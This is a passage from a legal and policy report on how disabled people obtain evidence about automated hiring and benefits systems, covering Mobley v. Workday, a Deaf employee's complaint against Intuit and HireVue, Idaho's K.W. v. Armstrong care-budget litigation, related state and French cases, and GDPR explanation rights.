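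The plaintiffs' lawyers made little use of discovery. In her *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), dated January 14, Judge Lin wrote that they had not subpoenaed any third parties and seemed to have left whole volumes of Workday's documents unread for months. Workday's evidence strongly suggested, she wrote, that they had been "asleep at the wheel". She questioned whether they could adequately represent a class that might include hundreds of millions of people. The lawyers disputed the accusation and said the AARP Foundation and others were in serious discussions about joining them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026).

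Workday was still producing documents at that point, so both sides were slow. But a right to demand evidence does little for applicants if their lawyers don't have the staff to read it.

### Jill Hughes and the medical gap

Mobley's disability claim concerns anxiety and depression. He asked to expand the case in November 2025, and Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, later joined as a named plaintiff. Her claim is closer to the situation of people whose illness shows only as a gap on their resume.

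On March 6, 2026, Judge Lin dismissed Hughes's claim but allowed Hughes to try again. HR Dive (2026) reported that the plaintiffs had made "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products disadvantage people with physical disabilities. Mobley could point to personality tests that might detect depression, but nobody had explained how such a test would detect asthma.

The new complaint, filed three weeks later, alleged that the tools use data points "commonly correlated" with conditions such as cancer and asthma, including interruptions in employment, medical-related leave and patterns that fit treatment and recovery.

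Workday objected that Lin had not given permission for a new theory about proxies, but on June 22, 2026, she disagreed and let the claim stand. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Lin held that the added allegations fell within the permission she had given in March. She did not find that Workday's tools use employment gaps, or that using such gaps would violate the ADA. In the same order, she struck out a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday is liable as an employer for using the tools on its own applicants, because the plaintiffs had no permission to add either.

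In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, written before the amendment, employment lawyer Heather Bussing argues that software can guess race, age or sex from a job application fairly well, but is unlikely to reveal that someone has cancer or asthma. That doubt is reasonable, but Hughes doesn't need the software to diagnose anything, because a rule that marks people down for employment gaps would be enough.

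Hughes needs evidence that Workday's tools contain, or have learned, a rule that lowers ratings for gaps in employment. Workday says Candidate Skills Match compares skills, and a tool that did only that would have no obvious use for dates. The plaintiffs also challenge Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job. An expert with access to both tools could submit the same application with and without a 14-month gap, and repeat this for a few hundred jobs. If the ratings never changed, that would seriously undermine her theory. If they consistently fell when the gap appeared, she would have much better evidence than any allegation about what hiring algorithms can do.

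Hughes's two complaints also show how hard it would be to bring such a case alone. Lin dismissed the first because Hughes couldn't describe how the software treated people like her, which an applicant has almost no way to find out. Hughes had joined a case in which other claims had survived and discovery was already under way. A cancer survivor who sued separately might have her case dismissed for the same reason before she could get any documents through discovery.

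### What Workday could keep back

The most important ruling on evidence came on May 29, 2026, from Laurel Beeler, the magistrate judge who handles discovery disputes in the Workday case. The plaintiffs wanted the data from Workday's tests for bias. According to Beeler's earlier discovery order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), they argued that even if attorney-client privilege applied, it covered only communications about the data and not the facts themselves. Workday answered that the underlying data were also protected because its lawyers had curated them.

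Beeler sided with Workday. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, she relied on Workday's representations that its lawyers curated the data, that the overall purpose of the tests was legal advice and not business use, and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator.

The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising the tests. Workday says in its public "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests its products for bias. Beeler ruled that mentioning outside the lawsuit that the tests exist did not waive the privilege. A company can therefore tell customers and applicants that it tests for bias and still keep the results from the people suing it. A month later, a Workday spokesperson told Reuters that the company rigorously tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected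 groups", which may well be true but which outsiders can't check.

The ruling addresses one of the vendors' complaints about disclosure, that a company which tests honestly gives its opponents evidence. A vendor whose lawyers direct the testing can look for problems and fix them in private, but nobody else learns what it found. Maatman and colleagues, who write for corporate clients of the law firm Duane Morris, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing to preserve the privilege. If vendors follow that advice, future plaintiffs will find even less evidence.

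Workday would probably put the privilege at risk if it used favourable results to defend itself at trial, because courts generally don't let a party rely on evidence it withholds from the other side. A law requiring vendors to file their results with a regulator would also remove one of Beeler's three reasons. Few courts have faced the question yet. Favro's *AI Governance* discusses the decision as one of three recent rulings that begin to define when AI-related data qualify for privilege.

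The second dispute was over the job applications, which an expert could use to compare how the software treated different people. Workday stores the applications, but its customers own them under a standard agreement that gives each customer "all right, title and interest" in its content (quoted in CDF Labor Law, 2026). The agreement lets Workday hand over data if a court orders it to. The plaintiffs argued that this gave Workday the control over the data that the discovery rules require. Beeler disagreed, because Workday had no right to obtain the data from its customers on demand.

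Some of the employers the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work out a solution together but didn't order one. A year earlier, Lin had expected Workday to be able to reach enough of the data to notify members of the age collective, partly because of the same clause in the contracts. The rulings don't strictly conflict, because finding people to notify is a different task from producing evidence. But under them, applicants can be invited to join the collective and still have no easy way to prove that they belong in it.

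The plaintiffs won the third dispute. Beeler ordered Workday to produce reports on its own workforce that it had prepared for federal agencies, because Workday uses the same tools as its customers and the reports are relevant to what it knew about disparities. The reports may help the race and sex claims more than the disability claims, since the annual EEO-1 report counts employees by race, ethnicity and sex but not by disability.

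| Evidence | Who has it | What the plaintiffs got |
|---|---|---|
| How Candidate Skills Match rates applications | Workday | A written description, now public |
| Which employers use the software | Workday | A customer list, in October 2025 |
| Results of bias tests | Workday and its lawyers | Nothing, because of privilege |
| Applications and their outcomes | Employers, though Workday stores them | No order against Workday; they have to ask each employer |
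| Workday's reports on its own workforce | Workday | An order to produce them |

Applicants may have a little more information than the table shows. Workday had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits, according to PYMNTS's summary of an analysis by Blanco, Medeiros and Ross of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. An expert could run new tests on that data if it includes enough detail about who the applicants were.

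Suing a vendor therefore has a drawback that wasn't obvious in 2024. The vendor designed the tool, but the results are spread across its customers. Someone who sued a single employer could demand the applications directly from that employer and subpoena the vendor for the design, but the case would be much smaller and would reveal little about other employers' software settings.

### Workday's answer in November 2026

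The plaintiffs asked Judge Lin on September 14, 2026, to let them represent nationwide classes of applicants, including disabled people. Workday replied on November 10 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny described in *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026). In one, Workday opposes the classes, and in the other it asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined.

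Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the applicants challenge. It argues that the three disputed features (Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters) came from two companies and were trained on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. If so, a court would have to examine the hiring process job by job to decide whether the software acted as an employer's agent.

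This argument is especially strong against a disability class, since Mobley and Hughes have different conditions and may have encountered different software before being rejected. The plaintiffs' best reply would be to find one feature that handled gaps the same way for every employer that used it.

Workday also argues that for the overwhelming majority of people who joined the age collective, "there is no evidence" that its AI ever scored them. The company says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the discovery data don't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, that is a serious weakness in a case about whether software disadvantages older people.

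The point about scoring is less damaging than it sounds. Workday says the plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not, so roughly 18% had. Suppose someone applied to 10 employers picked at random from that group. The chance that at least one had a feature switched on would be

$$1 - 0.82^{10} \approx 0.86$$

Applicants don't choose employers at random, and an employer that enabled a feature may not have used it for every job. But it is possible that most of the 15,000 encountered the software at some point and that hardly any of them can prove it. The employers have the proof, and the plaintiffs have been slow to get it.

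Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had enabled a feature. This weakens the inference that a quick rejection came from a biased algorithm, which the case relied on in 2024. It also confirms that applicants can't tell from a rejection whether software contributed to it.

These are one side's arguments, and Lin has not ruled on them. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she refuses to certify the classes, Mobley and Hughes could still pursue their disability claims individually, but they would have to show what the software did to their own applications.

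### A Deaf employee's video interview

The second case concerns D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who worked for the tax software company Intuit. She uses American Sign Language and speaks English with a deaf accent. The details below are allegations from the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination*.

D.K. started at Intuit in late 2019, answering customers' tax questions. One of her performance scores came from software that compared her words with a script. When the score was low, she and her manager worked out that the software was getting her words wrong and reporting departures from the script that she hadn't made. Intuit told her it could not measure how closely she followed the script any more accurately, and moved her from phone calls to written chat. Her other scores were strong. She received a bonus every year, and in 2021 Intuit promoted her to a position supporting about 400 other tax staff.

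In 2023 D.K. warned the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue's video interviews might exclude disabled applicants. The following spring, after a manager encouraged her, she applied for a promotion to seasonal manager. On June 21, 2024, Intuit sent her an invitation to a HireVue interview. The invitation described possible video, essay and multiple-choice questions with time limits, but not how her answers would be assessed. It gave an address for technical support but no contact for accommodations.

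D.K. asked for a human captioner, which most applicants would not have done. She knew from her work that some of the spoken content lacked subtitles, and she knew how to request an accommodation. Intuit told her that she could turn on subtitles in HireVue. When the interview began, she found no such option and had to use her web browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes, especially with complicated words. The assessment took about three hours. She had been afraid to ask Intuit to waive the interview in case this hurt her chances.

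Intuit rejected D.K. by automated email in August. In September she received advice that included giving more concise answers, adapting her communication style and to "practice active listening". In an account published by the ACLU of Oklahoma, she later called the advice about listening "not only ignorant" but "deeply offensive" to a Deaf woman. In October she asked for her personnel file, which Colorado law entitled her to. By the time of the complaint, Intuit had sent only a few documents.

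The ACLU's theory is that HireVue can use speech recognition to turn a candidate's answers into text, a language model to interpret the text, and another system to score the result, so a transcription error carries through to the score. The ACLU cites a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues in which several speech-recognition systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, ten times the error rate for other speakers. At that rate, a sensible answer about handling a late employee could easily look rambling or unclear.

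The ACLU gives no error rates for HireVue's own system, and software may not have scored this interview. D.K. believed the feedback came from HireVue's automated analysis because of the return address and generic wording. Her lawyers describe what the platform "can" do, and a person at Intuit could have watched the recording and written the same advice. Both companies deny the allegations.

Her accommodation claim doesn't depend on any of this. She asked for captions in writing before the test, and Intuit knew she was Deaf. The dispute is over whether the accommodation she got was effective. Intuit can defend its cheaper alternative only if it worked, and the subtitles it promised weren't there. She could also claim, without the scoring code, that the test measured her speech instead of her management skills, though the code would help.

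The ACLU, the nonprofit Public Justice and two other organisations filed the complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC on March 19, 2025, according to Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025). No decision or lawsuit appears to have followed by late 2026. The EEOC keeps charges confidential while it investigates, so the public knows the details only because D.K.'s lawyers published them. If the companies settle at this stage, other deaf applicants may never learn whether the software scored her.

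### What each side can fairly take from this

People who think the ADA already covers automated systems can point to Lin's remark that there was "no need to wait for a legislative fix" before holding vendors responsible. She based that conclusion on a definition Congress wrote in 1990. Her ruling is a trial court decision that other courts don't have to follow, and Workday can still contest the facts behind it. Supporters of this view can't yet say that discovery makes up for the lack of disclosure. After almost four years, the plaintiffs have a description of the tools and some names, and the parties are still fighting over nearly everything else.

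Both cases offer qualified support for documentation. Experts told Reuters that lawsuits are rare partly because many applicants don't know when employers use AI, and apart from a suit against another vendor, Eightfold, applicants have few examples to follow. Mobley had to infer automated screening from the time on a rejection email. D.K. could ask for captions only because she already knew the platform. Knowing in advance did not get her a captioner, but it left her with a written request and a written refusal that could support a complaint.

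Nobody has proved that the vendors' software discriminates against disabled people, and Workday may be right that its customers' settings vary too much for one trial. Its argument that its tests should reassure people is weaker. The public learned from the "AI Fact Sheet" that tests existed, but not how disabled applicants fared in them. This supports the disability scholars' worry that disclosure can make a system look respectable without opening it to scrutiny.

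The most useful evidence for applicants with disabilities so far has been what they can create themselves, such as a dated request for a specific accommodation, a copy of the reply, and a screenshot showing that subtitles were missing. Nobody has to examine an algorithm to get this evidence, and vendors can't claim privilege over it.

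## What happened when courts made states disclose home-care formulas

The plaintiffs suing Workday are still trying to find out how its software rates people. In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities got the formula behind their care budgets within weeks of suing the state. Their case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, began in January 2012 and was still unfinished in 2026, long enough to show how much the disclosure helped.

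### A cut with a secret reason

Idaho's Medicaid programme, which the state and federal governments fund jointly, pays for help at home for about 3,600 adults who would otherwise qualify for institutional care. Each year the state sets a budget for each person, the most they can spend on services.

K.W., the lead plaintiff, was 30, had severe epilepsy and needed trained staff around the clock. According to the complaint, which Courthouse News' *What's the Big Secret?* summarises, the state cut K.W.'s budget by more than $20,000 in one year. A hearing officer reversed the cut after finding that the only alternative to an adequate budget was an institution, which would cost the state significantly more. The state then cut the next budget by 29%. Other plaintiffs alleged cuts of up to 42%.

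When the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Eppink, asked why the figures had fallen, the state told him the method was a trade secret (Stanley, 2017, *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*). People who appealed could see the assessor's answers and the final budget, but not how the software calculated the budget from those answers.

Within a couple of weeks of the filing, Judge B. Lynn Winmill ordered the state to disclose the formula. He also stopped the cuts, and the two sides later agreed to a preliminary injunction that restored the plaintiffs' budgets to their pre-July 2011 levels.

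### How answers became dollars

A contractor's assessor visited each person, usually with a guardian or relative present, and filled in a six-page inventory of needs. For using the toilet, for example, the assessor chose between "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support". The assessor then typed the answers into a spreadsheet that assigned each one a dollar amount, which the assessor didn't have to know.

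The formula was as simple as the one at the start of this report. One plaintiff, K.C., began with the same kind of base amount as everyone else. The software subtracted money because of K.C.'s age and added some because of K.C.'s living situation:

$$24{,}476.75 - 3{,}190.68 + 8{,}881.87 = 30{,}167.94$$

Other answers then moved the total up or down until the software reached a final budget.

The software then compared the result with the person's budget for the previous year. If the two differed by more than 25%, it used a higher or lower version of the calculation. The state explained this to recipients with an example, which appears in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2012). The three people in the table have the same calculated budget.

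| Last year's budget | Calculated budget | Difference | Budget assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| $62,000 | $40,800 | −34% | $57,600 |
| $52,000 | $40,800 | −22% | $40,800 |
| $32,000 | $40,800 | +28% | $24,000 |

The rule seems meant to keep budgets close to the previous year's. But the person in the last row, whose calculated budget went up by $8,800, would lose $8,000. Someone who saw only the $24,000 would naturally assume that the assessor had found them less disabled.

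### What the experts found in the data

The state had derived its dollar amounts from a statistical analysis of past recipients' records. Once the plaintiffs had the formula and the data, they hired experts to examine them, at a cost that Eppink put at about $50,000. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes what had happened to the records:

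- The state started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010.
- It threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong.
- In 643 of the remaining records, the Medicaid number matched nothing in the state's systems.
- Many others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one with a budget of $24 million.
- The state loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 of them.

Nobody at the state found out at the time why the software had rejected the last 265. A later analysis showed that they lacked crucial answers from the assessments.

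Winmill put the share of records lost at 66%, apparently counting from the roughly 2,200 left after the first discard. The state used 21% of all 3,512 records.

The state replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound result. That could be true if the missing records resembled the others, but the state's own analyst had found that a change in record-keeping left the region around Caldwell substantially under-represented. If care cost more there, the formula would tend to set budgets too low for people in that region. Winmill also thought that so many known errors suggested there were others not yet found.

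State officials had estimated that the tool gave too little to 10% to 15% of the programme's 3,600 recipients, or 360 to 540 people. The state defended the tool with figures showing that the average recipient spent less than their budget. Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics". Treviranus makes the same objection to judging a system by its overall accuracy.

Staff used to reconsider budgets on request, and they raised 62% of those they reconsidered. People with the worst results were probably the most likely to ask, so that figure can't be taken as the tool's overall error rate. Still, the review was catching mistakes, and the state abolished it without an equally effective replacement.

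The state knew it should recalculate the formula every year but had never done so. It had also never counted how many people received too little. A programme manager testified that the state had intended to test the tool regularly, but that lawyers advised it to stop any testing or improvement during the lawsuit. This somewhat supports the vendors' warning that fear of liability discourages testing. It also means that disclosure didn't lead the state to check its own work, and the plaintiffs had to pay for the checking.

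Eppink doubts that officials were hiding a tool they knew to be bad. When he questioned them under oath about how an assessment became a budget, each one named a colleague who would know, until they were "pointing around in a circle". If he is right, a law requiring the agency to disclose only what its staff already knew would have revealed very little.

### What the letter had to explain

The state had to send recipients a letter about their budgets, and Winmill rejected three versions of it. With the first, the state enclosed the person's completed inventory and spreadsheet, and argued that recipients could work out what had changed by comparing them with the previous year's. Winmill tried this for a plaintiff called K.S., whose budget had fallen from $42,887.07 to $34,218.66, and could not find the reason for the drop. K.S.'s needs didn't seem to have changed, and Winmill suspected that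 the state had altered some of the weights.

K.S. had the calculation but not an explanation. A recipient can therefore receive a lot of documentation without learning whether they have grounds for an appeal.

The state objected to the cost. It wanted two more analysts, at $131,600 a year, and thought a new database could cost millions. A former assessor testified that writing down which answers had changed, and why, would take 30 minutes at most per person. For 3,600 people, that is 1,800 hours a year, or about one full-time job. Winmill concluded that the state had overstated the expense.

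In the second letter, the state listed four things that might have affected the budget, including changes in the person's needs, the budget tool and Idaho law, and wrote that "a combination" of them was responsible. Winmill rejected this letter in March 2014, in *Memorandum Decision and Order*, because it didn't tell recipients which of the changes applied to them. The state had meanwhile sent the first letter to the federal Medicaid agency, which found it consistent with federal Medicaid rules. Winmill replied that the court decides what due process requires.

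The third letter came much closer. Its main fault was a box that assessors could tick if they had "observed or verified" a change. An assessor who had relied on a relative's remark could tick the box without mentioning the relative, so the recipient could not dispute the remark. Winmill suggested separate boxes for "observed" and "verified", with a space to explain how the assessor had verified the change.

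Under these rulings, a letter about a reduced budget has to cover:

- which of the person's answers or circumstances changed since last year
- what the assessor relied on, such as their own observation, a document or another person's statement
- which changes in the weights, the formula or Medicaid's rules affected this person's budget

The letter doesn't have to include the evidence, as both sides agreed. It should let the recipient tell whether an answer or a weight in the formula changed. It probably won't reveal a flaw in the formula, because the assessor and the official who fill in the letter may not know about one.

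### An appeal that people could use

In 2016, even a perfect letter would have done little to help people appeal in Idaho. The state would raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, but no law or regulation defined the phrase. The programme manager who reviewed appeals used her own judgement, and people who lost this first review weren't told why. At the next stage, a hearing officer could send a decision back but could not change a budget.

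Preparing an appeal took many hours, and nobody paid the people who helped. One service coordinator testified that none of her clients could do it alone and that most couldn't read the letter. 859 recipients had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them. When Eppink's side asked what the state did to ensure these people's appeals were filed, the programme manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

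Recipients also couldn't use the main evidence. Part of each budget depended on an interview about the person's abilities and behaviour. The assessor scored it in a 20-page booklet, copying the scores by hand from page to page, and an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let recipients look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at a hearing. The publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, had warned that copying the booklet would cost it sales and let people prepare their answers.

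Winmill gave the state 90 days to produce four plans: to let recipients use the relevant parts of the booklet in an appeal, to find each person a competent helper before confirming a cut, to define "health and safety" in writing, and to improve the tool and test it regularly. He thought a protective order, or releasing only the scoring pages, would address most of the publisher's concerns.

### Why the Constitution did more than the ADA

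Nearly all of these rulings rest on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which bars a state from taking a person's property without fair procedures. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied that guarantee to welfare payments and held that recipients must get the reasons for a cut and a real chance to dispute them. Medicaid regulations also require notices to give the reasons for the action and the rules behind it.

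Idaho argued that recipients had a right to services but not to any particular budget. Judge Winmill replied that the budget limits the services, so cutting the budget reduces the services a recipient can get. The federal appeals court agreed in 2015 that recipients have a property interest in their benefits, and upheld the injunction.

Courts decide which procedures are fair by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. Under this test, the recipient's interest in their budget outweighed the booklet's copyright. The test helps people who face secret formulas, because a tool's high error rate strengthens the case for disclosing how it works.

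Job applicants can't use this argument against a private employer, because due process binds governments and an applicant has no property right in a job they haven't been offered. Ruth, the applicant with a hand tremor, would have to rely on the ADA to challenge the game used to assess her, while a care recipient can demand an explanation without proving discrimination.

The ADA claim in the Idaho case was based on *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), in which the Supreme Court held that keeping disabled people in institutions without justification is discrimination. The federal appeals court that covers Idaho has applied this ruling to cuts in home care. A person can challenge a cut before they are in an institution, but must show that the cut puts them at serious risk of ending up in one.

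The plaintiffs asked Winmill to rule that any budget-driven reduction in their services would create that risk. He refused, because the 16 named plaintiffs had very different conditions and some were much more independent than others. A court would have to ask what each one would lose and whether another service could replace it. He also dismissed a claim that the programme was discriminatory on its face, and left the individual *Olmstead* claims undecided.

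So the ADA's focus on the individual, which helps someone in Ruth's position, made the law harder to use for 3,600 people at once. For these claims, a doctor or carer who could describe what would happen without night-time help would also have been more useful than the formula or a statistician.

The *Olmstead* argument has since become more contested. The Justice Department concluded in an opinion of June 18, 2026, that neither the ADA nor section 504 imposes an "integration mandate" on states in their treatment of mentally disabled people (quoted in Open Minds' *Department Of Justice, Office Of Legal Counsel Opinion*, 2026). The Illinois Council on Developmental Disabilities' *DOJ Opinion Challenges Olmstead Integration Mandate* (2026) explains that federal agencies generally treat such opinions as binding. Courts don't have to follow them, as Disability Rights California stresses, and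 this one doesn't overrule *Olmstead*. But Armour's *People With Disabilities Fear Service Cuts as Trump’s DOJ Questions Legal Protections* (2026) reports that some states already cite it in their own lawsuits.

Someone whose care budget falls can therefore expect less help from the federal government with an ADA claim. The right to an explanation is more secure because it comes from constitutional due process, which doesn't depend on how the Justice Department interprets the ADA. However, later rulings have made it harder to sue over the Medicaid Act itself.

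### Money restored, formula unfinished

Idaho recipients got their budgets restored as well as a better letter. In March 2014 Winmill extended the injunction from the named plaintiffs to everyone in the programme. The state estimated that restoring their budgets would cost $16,357,498, or about $4,500 per person. The ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*, published after the 2016 judgment, puts the amount at about $30 million a year for a class of about 4,000. The state's estimate is safer to rely on, because the state was arguing against the restoration and had no reason to understate its cost.

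B.B., a 26-year-old plaintiff with an intellectual disability, relied on his budget to keep a part-time job. He worked with the help of a coach, who cost $13,650 a year, and the budget had been cut by 27%.

The order applied only to the future, because the Constitution generally prevents federal courts from making a state repay benefits it has already withheld. Class members got nothing from the order for the care they went without between July 2011 and March 2014.

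Two years before he ruled on the quality of the data, Winmill restored the budgets because the state hadn't explained the cuts. Disclosing the formula led to the 2016 judgment against the tool. But if he had ordered disclosure without an injunction, recipients would have spent four years on reduced budgets while the experts did their work.

The two sides settled after the judgment, and Winmill approved the agreement in January 2017. The state promised a new budget tool and aimed to finish it in two years. Until the tool is finished, each person's budget stays at the highest level they have had since July 1, 2011, and Medicaid pays trained coordinators to help with appeals, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. Under an earlier partial settlement, the public can inspect the state's methods for setting budgets.

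The state has never introduced the new tool. After a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers reviewed three assessments, the state chose the Supports Intensity Scale, which belongs to the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD). In 2021 the lawyers asked for recipients to have access to the manual that tells assessors how to score the answers. AAIDD refused, although it sold the manual on its website without requiring buyers to certify that they were qualified.

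In a 2023 *Memorandum Decision and Order*, Magistrate Judge Candy Dale of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho ruled that the state could not keep the assessors' manual from people throughout an appeal. The state had offered them every question, every rating and the scoring key. Dale found that this might not be enough, because only the manual told assessors what to consider when they rated an item such as "interacting with community members". Without it, a recipient couldn't show that an assessor had applied the scale wrongly. As a compromise, she suggested that independent assessors with access to the manual could help recipients and testify for them.

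AAIDD refused to let recipients have the manual under any circumstances and had already let its contract with Idaho expire, so the state had to start looking for another tool. The need to disclose the manual therefore delayed the reform that recipients had been promised. The state could have avoided much of this delay by asking whether recipients would be allowed to see the manual before it chose the tool, but apparently nobody in the working group, including the plaintiffs' lawyers, thought to ask.

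Winmill held the state in contempt in March 2025, mainly for a different delay. The state had missed a June 2022 deadline after deciding on its own to postpone the new tool, when pandemic funding rules would have required it to run the old and new assessments side by side. Winmill found contempt a close question because the state had made serious efforts (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, *Memorandum Decision & Order*, 2025). He ordered the state to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring, but refused to rewrite the temporary budget rules. After 13 years on the case, he had learned that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

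A special master, an outside expert who reports to the judge, now helps the two sides choose a replacement. In September 2025 the state was still holding public sessions on how to select an assessment, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The state says in the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) that it has had to go "back to square one".

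That document also includes an option to cut what the state pays care providers, which would bring the total reduction since September 2025 to 10%. News From The States reports that lawmakers cut rates for disability care in the 2026 session. The settlement protects a recipient's budget, but it can't guarantee that anyone will provide care at the new rate.

### Arkansas, West Virginia and Tennessee

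Other states' cases suggest that the early injunction was the most valuable part of the Idaho litigation. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses to set weekly hours of home care. That year, in *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, a federal judge found that the state's notices didn't adequately explain cuts to recipients' hours. The ruling entitled recipients to a better explanation, but the state could keep using the algorithm.

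A second group of recipients did better in state court with a narrower argument, that Arkansas had adopted the algorithm without properly notifying the public. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the plaintiffs' hours of care while the case continued, and in 2018 a trial judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm. The litigation also revealed that the software had handled diabetes and cerebral palsy incorrectly. Because the plaintiffs' victory concerned how the state had made the rule, Arkansas was free to adopt a new assessment by the proper procedure, and did so in 2019.

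*Michael T. v. Bowling* is closer to the Idaho case. West Virginia used a contractor's proprietary algorithm to set budgets for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. In September 2016 a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction on due process grounds, because recipients had no clear standards they could use to check or challenge their budgets. The judge modified the injunction in 2018, after the state designed another method. As in Arkansas, the court objected to how the state had set budgets, and recipients had no guarantee that a lawful method would give them as much care.

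The Tennessee case, *A.M.C. v. Smith*, is about people losing Medicaid altogether. Families sued in 2020 over eligibility software that had loaded the wrong data and assigned people to the wrong households. After a trial, a federal judge ruled in August 2024 that the state had violated the Medicaid Act, due process and the ADA.

The Tennessee case is unusual because the court ruled under the ADA, while Winmill never decided the main disability claims in Idaho. The ruling suggests that the Act can apply to how an automated benefits system treats disabled people as a group, even if nobody is at risk of being institutionalized. But it is one trial court's decision, and an appeals court could reverse it. A ruling that the state broke the law also doesn't by itself restore coverage to each person who lost it.

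### A French case that began with the code

In France, the family benefits agency, CNAF, uses an algorithm to score households and decide whose claims its staff should check. Before going to court, the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net used public-records requests to obtain the source code of older versions of the algorithm. It found that receiving the disabled adults' allowance while working could raise a person's score.

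In October 2024 it joined Amnesty International and other organisations in asking the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. The organisations could identify a rule that singled out some disabled people without waiting for one of them to be investigated and ask why. In Idaho, by contrast, nobody saw the formula until recipients had lost part of their care.

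## Disclosure duties in data protection, accessibility and AI laws

Idaho's care recipients got their formula by suing under a constitutional guarantee that doesn't bind private employers. Laws on privacy, accessibility and artificial intelligence might give other disabled people similar information without a lawsuit. The European Union's laws offer the most to a rejected job applicant. Several American states have passed notice laws, but many of the duties in them hadn't taken effect by December 2026, and these laws do little for people who depend on home care or captions.

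### What people in the EU can already ask for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to employers, public agencies and app makers. The disclosures required by Article 13 nearly answer the three questions about data that accessibility researchers put to the White House. An organisation that collects data from someone must tell them why it wants the data, who will receive it and how long it will be kept. The organisation must also tell them before it uses the data for a new purpose.

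The organisation may describe the recipients by category, so a person who talks through a tablet app might read only that "service providers" receive their messages. They can then ask for the recipients' names under Article 15. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people who ask are generally entitled to those names.

Articles 13 to 15 also require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that fall under Article 22. These are decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations must provide this information when they obtain the data, and again if the person requests it. They normally have a month to answer a request, plus two more if it is complex.

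The leading case on what this information must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information showing that her credit standing was very good, and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet added nothing, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went back to court.

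The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that a company might explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. Judge Winmill had noticed the same problem in Idaho, where K.S. received the whole calculation and still couldn't tell why the budget had fallen.

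Some explanations of this kind would help Ruth, the applicant with a hand tremor, much more than others. An employer could truthfully tell her that 17 more correct answers would have earned her an interview, but that has nothing to do with her tremor. If it told her that clicking 0.4 seconds sooner on each screen would have earned her a pass, she would have evidence that the game had measured how fast she moved her hands. The ruling leaves national courts to decide which explanation is sufficient.

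Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country can't bar access to trade secrets as a general rule, as Austria had done. This is a sensible answer to vendors' objections about secrecy, but CK waited more than five years after her 2019 victory to learn what the company had to explain.

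The right to an explanation covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so an employer can avoid it by having a recruiter make a real decision with an automated score as one factor. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), when it ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to software that ranks 1,000 applicants for a recruiter who reads only the first 50.

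The right to a copy of one's own data applies whether a person or an automated system made the decision, so Ruth could request the vendor's record of her pointer movements in either case. The record would probably help her more than the explanation, because it could show that her tremor lowered her score.

Article 12 requires all this information to be in an "easily accessible form", but the GDPR doesn't mention braille or screen readers. A blind applicant who receives a scan that screen readers can't read would have a good argument under Article 12 and a clearer one under equality law.

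### The AI Act's postponed duties

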